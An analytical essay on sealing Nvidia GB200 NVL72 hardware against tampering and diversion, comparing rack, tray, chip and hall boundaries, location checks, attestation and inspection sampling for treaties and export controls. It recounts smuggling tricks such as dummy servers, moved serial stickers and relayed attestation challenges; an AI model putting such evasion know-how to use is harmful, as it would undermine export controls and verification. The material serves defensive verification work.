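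Size seems to affect what smugglers choose. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* relays a claim by The Information's unnamed sources that smugglers set up real data centres in Southeast Asia, dismantle them after the inspection, and take the servers to China in suitcases. The smugglers reportedly prefer servers with eight accelerators to the NVL72 because these are smaller and easier to hide. Nvidia called the idea far-fetched and said it had seen no evidence of it. An eight-accelerator server weighs more than 100 kg, so any suitcases probably held parts. An NVL72 compute tray is lighter than such a server.

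Smugglers' preference for small servers may have as much to do with power and cooling as with size. A server with eight B200s draws about 14 kW and can be air-cooled, so many more buildings can run one than can run an NVL72. The NVL72 was also new in 2025, and there were fewer to divert. The cases don't show how much of the preference is due to weight. As Nvidia sells more of its accelerators in racks, smugglers will have fewer small servers to choose from, and the Shanghai rack suggests that at least some will adapt.

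### Changing the hardware where it stands

Someone who wants to clip a probe to the spine, disturb a voltage regulator or copy a drive doesn't need to move anything.

The rack's weight can help a host that has hidden a device inside it. An inspector can take a suspect chip or small server to a laboratory, but has to examine an NVL72 in the host's building or take out its trays one at a time. Neither is a good way to find a device hidden behind the spine. Removing the whole rack would also take 72 accelerators out of service, so the host would have good grounds to object.

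### Adding a seal and a location check

A location check is a way to find out roughly where a device is. A trusted computer at a known place sends the device a random number, and the device signs it and sends it back. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so the delay limits how far away the device can be:

greatest distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

A reply to Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds must come from less than 500 km away. Shanghai is about 3,750 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 37 milliseconds. The check can't distinguish two buildings in the same city, so it is more useful for export controls than for detecting whether a state has moved racks to a secret site nearby.

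| Event | Rack's weight | Rack seal | Location check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the intact rack | Makes the move slow and conspicuous | Stays unbroken | Reveals a long move when the rack next replies |
| Removing trays | Barely matters | Shows or detects the opening | Works only if the trays themselves reply |
| Modifying hardware in place | Does nothing | Shows or detects the opening | Does nothing |

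The seal and the location check also protect each other. If the device that responds to the location check is fixed to the enclosure, an owner could ship the trays to another country and leave the empty cabinet behind, where the device would still pass. The seal should therefore erase the device's signing key when somebody opens the rack. Then 139 devices, one per rack, can cover all 10,008 accelerators. The seal also stops the owner from extracting the key and using it in a fake device.

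Signed replies would have helped against some of the tricks in the Supermicro case, because a dummy server with a copied serial-number sticker can't sign a random number without the real server's key. According to EconoTimes, prosecutors allege that the 2,107 servers that inspectors counted in August 2025 were non-working dummies, and that before another inspection that December the smugglers used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers from one machine to another.

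Location checks would also reduce the need for access. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, in June 2025 after getting the impression that Megaspeed didn't want some of its boxes inspected. Epoch AI cites a Bloomberg count of at least 136,000 accelerators that Megaspeed had imported, compared with about 86,000 that Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Regular signed replies from the accelerators would have shown much earlier which of the other 50,000 or so were still where they should be and which had stopped replying.

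Nvidia has begun to build a technology called Fleet Intelligence, which Huang said helps locate chips and detect smuggling, according to Mollman. How much it adds to supplier control depends on whether an owner can switch it off or fake its reports.

A rack that doesn't reply is harder to deal with than one that replies falsely. A rack has to be off while it travels, and a flight from Kuala Lumpur to Shanghai takes about five hours. If a supplier waits a day before investigating a silent rack that has been moved, it will find only an empty space. A treaty inspector could use that space as evidence, but a supplier needs the accelerators to stop working until they pass a new location check, which would require changes to the trays.

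## Choosing between a sealed rack, sealed trays and both

A supplier that has to change the trays anyway may prefer to seal each tray and leave the cabinet open. Treaty inspectors and AI laboratories face the same choice, which depends largely on how much hardware one enclosure should hold.

### Large enclosures and small ones

Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be faster to deploy, since a rack-sized one can follow MGX, the open rack standard that the NVL72 uses, without Nvidia's help. The strongest objection is that a rack enclosure's pipes, vents and cable holes also suit only one generation, so Vera Rubin would need a new one. Standard dimensions also exist for trays. But a GB200 tray is only 44 mm high, so a sensor mesh would probably have to line the inside of Nvidia's casing, and fitting it would mean opening all 3,753 compute and switch trays at the example site. A rack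 enclosure is therefore still faster to deploy on hardware that owners already have.

Larger enclosures also need opening more often, because an enclosure with more accelerators is more likely to have one fail. Petrie and Aarne would prefer never to reopen an enclosure. If 5% of accelerators fail each year, 97% of racks will have at least one failure within a year, compared with 18% of trays. At that rate, two spare trays only delay opening the rack by some months.

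Rack seals would be more practical if accelerators failed less often, and there is some evidence that they do. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 accelerators at a US supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. Physical replacements are more relevant to a seal than the interruptions Salpekar and colleagues counted. If this rate held for an NVL72, only 28% of racks would have a failed accelerator in a given year, and with two spare trays, about 78% would go five years without being opened because of failed accelerators. But the estimate rests on only about five replacements a year, and the chips were older A100s and H100s. The true rate for an NVL72 could lie anywhere between this figure and Salpekar and colleagues' higher one, and the case for rack seals depends heavily on it.

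A larger surface leaves more room for flaws. The rack has 8.7 square metres of wall, while a tray 44 cm wide and 80 cm deep has about 0.8, so a sealed rack gives an attacker about ten times as much area to choose from. But sealing racks takes less wall across the whole site, about 1,200 square metres compared with 3,000 for trays, so the designer can spend more on each enclosure. If the owner accepts an extra cost of 1% on a $3.1 million rack, the budget is $31,000 for one rack seal or about $1,150 for each of its 27 trays.

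The last objection is that breaking into one rack enclosure gives access to 72 accelerators, compared with four for a tray. If both took the same effort, the rack would take one-eighteenth as much effort per accelerator. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and they find the cost per device difficult to estimate, so nobody can say whether a rack wall would be 18 times as hard to defeat as a tray's. But once through the wall, a host that wants to cheat on a treaty still has to modify the boards one by one, which takes the same effort in either design. The need to modify each board doesn't stop a thief who needs only one device.

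### Rack, tray, package and hall

The table adds two other boundaries, a seal around each chip's package and one around the hall that holds all 139 racks.

| | Rack | Tray | Chip package | Hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seals at the example site | 139 | 3,753, including 1,251 on switch trays | 10,008 | 1 |
| Accelerators per breach | 72 | 4 | 1 | 10,008 |
| Fast links exposed | None | 720,576 wire pairs | 720,576 wire pairs | None |
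| Openings per year for failed accelerators | 45 to 500 | None, but staff replace 45 to 500 sealed trays | None | Staff enter daily |
| Readiness | Shielded cabinets on sale, but not for detecting tampering | A certified server on sale, but nothing for an NVL72 tray | Needs new chips, 3.7 to 7.9 years | Guarded and shielded rooms exist |

Rack enclosures are less ready for this use than they may seem. ETS-Lindgren's *5260 Shielded Rack Enclosure (SRE)* (2026) has front and back doors and a customisable cable panel. Its internal rack carries up to 1,361 kg, which is almost exactly what a GB200 NVL72 weighs with its own frame. The heavier GB300 version would exceed that limit, and both systems are six units too tall for the enclosure. For trays, the closest product is the server in HashiCorp's partner listing, which doesn't specify how much heat the enclosure can handle.

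Encryption could change the third row. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes servers with Intel processors that encrypt the NVLink traffic between accelerators. With that encryption, NVLink traffic outside sealed trays would be ciphertext, which removes the best argument for sealing the whole rack. The example site can't use this because its racks have Grace CPUs.

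### How many seals the inspectors have to check

Suppose the host has tampered with 360 accelerators, which fill 90 trays. The inspectors make one visit and choose at random, the host can't predict their choice, and every broken seal shows. If the 90 trays fill five whole racks, the chance of missing all five has one factor for each rack the inspectors check:

chance of missing = 134/139 × 133/138 × 132/137 × …

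The product falls below 5% at the 62nd factor. The same calculation gives the other figures in the table.

| Tampered hardware | Rack seals to check, of 139 | Compute tray seals to check, of 2,502 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 trays filling 5 racks | 62 | 81 |
| 90 trays, one in each of 90 racks | 3 | 81 |
| 18 trays filling 1 rack | 133 | 383 |
| 18 trays, one in each of 18 racks | 20 | 383 |

The number of seals at a site matters much less than the number the host has to break. With rack seals, inspectors need only 3 checks if the host spreads its tampering out, but 62 if it tampers with five whole racks. The host would choose five whole racks, which are also more useful for a secret project because the accelerators keep their fast network. An inspectorate with rack seals should therefore plan for 62 checks. With tray seals, the arrangement of the tampering makes no difference.

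Tray seals save less work than one might expect from a sample of only 81 trays out of 2,502. Eighty-one randomly chosen trays sit in about 62 different racks, so inspectors visit as many racks as before. If they know that the host needs whole racks, they can check one tray in each of 62 racks and have the same 95% chance. Inspectors can see only the front of an installed tray, and sliding it out to examine the other sides takes four accelerators offline.

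Sealing racks requires a very good seal, because inspectors have far fewer broken seals to find than they would with sealed trays. If they notice only half of the broken seals they look at, they have to check 126 racks or about 160 trays for a 95% chance of finding one. If they notice fewer than 45%, even checking all 139 racks isn't enough, because only five rack seals are broken. With 90 broken tray seals, checking every tray would reach 95% even if inspectors noticed only one in thirty.

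The inspectors can also spread the work over several visits. If they check a new random sample of 14 racks each month for six months, they have a 96% chance of finding at least one of the five. This assumes that the host can't repair or replace a seal between visits.

At a much larger scale, the size of the enclosure hardly changes how many enclosures inspectors must check. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers a deliberately high total of 2.5 billion chips and a violation that takes 10,000 of them. Inspectors would have to check about 580,000 chips for a 90% chance of detecting it. If the chips sat in racks of 72 and the violator filled whole racks, inspectors would need to check almost as many racks, because the violator's share of the total is the same. By comparison, the paper counts 25,000 seals verified by the International Atomic Energy Agency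 in 2019 and 2020. If the world had only five million accelerators, about 1,150 checks would be enough. Larger enclosures can still reduce the checking effort per accelerator, and a small site such as the example gains more from careful planning than a national total does.

### What happens before the first seal

An intact seal shows that nobody has changed the contents since the rack or tray was sealed. If the host hid a radio behind the spine before then, the seal helps keep it hidden. The initial inspection is therefore as important as the seal, and it is easiest at the factory of the integrator, the company that assembles trays into racks.

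At the factory, the trays are still out of the cabinet and contain no customer data, so inspectors can open a random sample and compare the boards with reference photographs. If somebody has modified 90 of the 2,502 compute trays, opening 81 trays at random gives the usual 95% chance of finding at least one modified tray. The inspectors should also choose which racks go to the example site, so that the host can't send a modified rack there. Then they watch the integrator close the cabinet and fit the numbered seals.

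They have to examine the enclosure as well. Petrie and colleagues want every party to be satisfied with how the supply chain for enclosures and guarantee processors is monitored. A state that distrusts the integrator's country will want its own people in the integrator's factory, which may be harder to negotiate than access to the data centre.

Avellar and Grunewald list shipping records that an auditor can compare, such as the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill and the warehouse's receiving reports, but warn that companies can forge documents. A factory seal makes the paperwork less important, because the inspectors can check on arrival that the numbers match and the sensors' log has no gaps. The sensors need to run on battery during the journey, and a lorry's vibration should not set them off.

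Once the rack is running, inspectors can check the identity of its components electronically. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening by serial number first, then confirming with a signed statement from the powered-on chip, since labels are easy to copy. Rezabek, Kilbourn and Carle (2025) point out in *Proof of Cloud* that this kind of attestation certifies what code is running but not where, so a dishonest host can pass the challenge to a genuine machine elsewhere and return that machine's answer. They propose tying the statement to a second security chip in the same chassis. An inspector standing next to the rack can more simply unplug the outside cables and send the challenge over their own cable, while the enclosure's shielding blocks any hidden radio that might relay it. Ansari still rates attestation on AI accelerators as needing research before governance can rely on it, so inspectors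 shouldn't skip the photographs.

The last step is to record a baseline. It should include:

- the serial number and position of every tray
- the seal numbers, with photographs of each joint
- the number and type of holes in the wall
- the sensors' readings and the power draw when the rack is off, idle and fully loaded

Both sides should sign the record and keep a copy, so that neither can change it later.

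Racks that are already in use have no factory record. If a team needs half an hour to open and search each tray, searching all 3,753 trays at the example site would take 47 working weeks. Searching only a sample would take a few days but leave a real chance of missing a single modified tray. That risk is acceptable for a treaty but much less acceptable for protecting weights.

Even factory custody starts too late to prevent an adversary from planting flaws during chip manufacture. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single way of verifying a chip's design and fabrication gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

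### Sealing the whole site

In his talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposes the largest boundary, the whole data centre. He would extend attestation to every component and combine it with tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders can verify. An operator could then prove to a regulator, moment to moment, that the site is secure and show what it is running. Aarne expects customers to value this too, and their demand could pay for some of the development. In his view, much of the technology exists, but there are no precise standards that a law or treaty could refer to.

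Avellar and Grunewald say each camera should sign its footage with a key in its hardware and stand in view of at least one other camera, so that nobody can tamper with it unseen. The cameras built for nuclear inspections aren't commercially available, and generated video is now good enough to replace a live feed. Avellar and Grunewald suggest adding laser scanners that watch the same area, because a host would then have to fake several systems at once.

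A site boundary can detect things that rack seals miss, such as undeclared racks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests comparing a data centre's power draw with what its declared chips should use. Five undeclared racks would add 0.6 megawatts, about 3.6%, to the 16.7 megawatts that the example site's racks draw. Accurate meters could probably detect that increase if the load were steady. Aarne's cameras could also monitor the cables to Cankaya and colleagues' fingerprinting device.

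The weakness is that staff work inside the boundary every day. A technician who has passed the door can reach all 10,008 accelerators, and the camera footage has to show what they did behind a cabinet. This boundary is a poor defence on its own, but it adds a lot to a rack seal. No boundary at a declared site covers an undeclared one. Avellar and Grunewald note that inspections focused on known facilities contributed to the failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear programme.

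The same question of scale arises for weight protection, where Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether to isolate a Weight Enclave by rack, room or building. The answer probably depends on the workload. A GB200 rack has about 13 terabytes of fast accelerator memory, so it can easily hold a one-terabyte model and could be its own enclave when running it. Each such rack would then need its own limiter on outgoing data, which means checking 139 limiters instead of one. Training across many racks can't work under such a limit, so its enclave has to be at least a room. The draft already puts these systems inside a guarded and shielded room, so a rack-level enclave would add an inner barrier without replacing the outer one.

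### Choosing for each use

Four questions settle most cases:

1. Will someone the owner doesn't control look at the seal before the tampering pays off? If not, the enclosure has to react by itself.
2. How much hardware does the attacker need? If one device is enough, checking a random sample is no use.
3. Does the fast network stay in one cabinet, and is it encrypted? An unencrypted network in one cabinet favours the rack. Encryption makes trays practical, and a network that spans cabinets needs a seal around all of them.
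4. How often will the enclosure need opening, and who can attend?

For treaty inspection, the rack is the right unit to seal at the example site. Inspectors do check the seals, and useful cheating takes hundreds of accelerators. The fast network is unencrypted and stays inside the cabinet, and one team can attend every repair, even at 500 a year. Based on the third question, a site built on Huawei's CloudMatrix should be sealed around the row or the hall instead.

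A wall around unmodified trays can't disable the accelerators, so a supplier that wants that control needs a tamper response inside each tray, and eventually inside the chip. A response in the tray also limits a false alarm to four accelerators instead of 72.

Sealed trays have another advantage for a supplier, which is that the owner can send them away for inspection. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the US government ask owners to deliver randomly chosen chips to a nearby embassy, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. The owner of an NVL72 could send a sealed tray by courier, and embassy staff could check its seal and identity together. A sealed rack is too heavy to send, and taking a tray out of it breaks the seal. If 90 of the site's 2,502 trays had gone to another country, requests for 81 random trays would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Those 81 trays are worth about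 $14 million, so the requests would have to be spread over months. An owner who openly defies the supplier will ignore the requests, and then only the response in the tray helps.

If the goal is to protect model weights, tray seals limit what a thief finds in memory, since a tray holds only about an eighteenth of a model spread across the rack. They don't help if the tray also holds the keys to a stored copy of the model. On a GB200, the NVLink spine is unencrypted and has to be inside the boundary, so the owner should seal the rack, have it erase its keys when an alarm goes off, and keep it in a guarded room. On hardware that encrypts NVLink, the owner could seal the trays instead and avoid opening the cabinet seal for each repair.

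### One seal inside another

A site can seal both the rack and its trays. Petrie and Aarne favour several layers, because an outer enclosure makes it harder to bring tools to an inner one. For treaty inspection, each layer of a nested design could be assigned a task suited to its size.

The rack provides the evidence of tampering. Its wall has the sensors, the numbered seals and the device that sends a signed "all OK" signal, so only 139 sets of sensors can raise false alarms.

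The trays have cheap numbered seals and no sensors, so technicians can still swap them. To repair a rack, they remove a tray with its seal unbroken and replace it with one from a sealed stock. Somebody reaching into the empty slot could touch the spine's connectors, but couldn't get at the boards in the neighbouring trays without breaking a seal. Inspectors can also check the fronts of the other 17 trays while the door is open. At a 5% failure rate, almost every rack gets this check within a year without an extra visit, but only about a quarter do at 0.45%. Inspectors would then have to open some racks just to read the tray seals, or leave those seals unread.

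Each accelerator holds a key that identifies it. A rack's accelerators can join the cluster only if the rack's signal is in order and each accelerator signs a challenge with its key. If the rack's alarm goes off, the other racks stop accepting all 72 of its accelerators until an inspector has looked inside. The host could still run them as a separate secret cluster, but the declared site would lose them, and inspectors would know from the missing signal where to look.

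On GB200 racks, which may lack Nvidia's attestation, a guarantee processor in a tray's drive slot could hold a key for all four of the tray's accelerators. The tray's seal would then matter more, because only the seal would stop the host from moving that processor to another tray.

Sealing both the rack and its trays adds protection only if the two layers fail independently. If inspectors notice half of broken rack seals and, independently, half of broken tray seals, they notice 75% of break-ins that damage both. A host that has learned to open one supplier's seal without a trace can open every seal of the same type, so the racks and trays should use different sealing methods from different makers. When accelerators come with their own enclosures, the inspectorate could let the host open racks for routine repairs without a witness and keep its visits for random checks.
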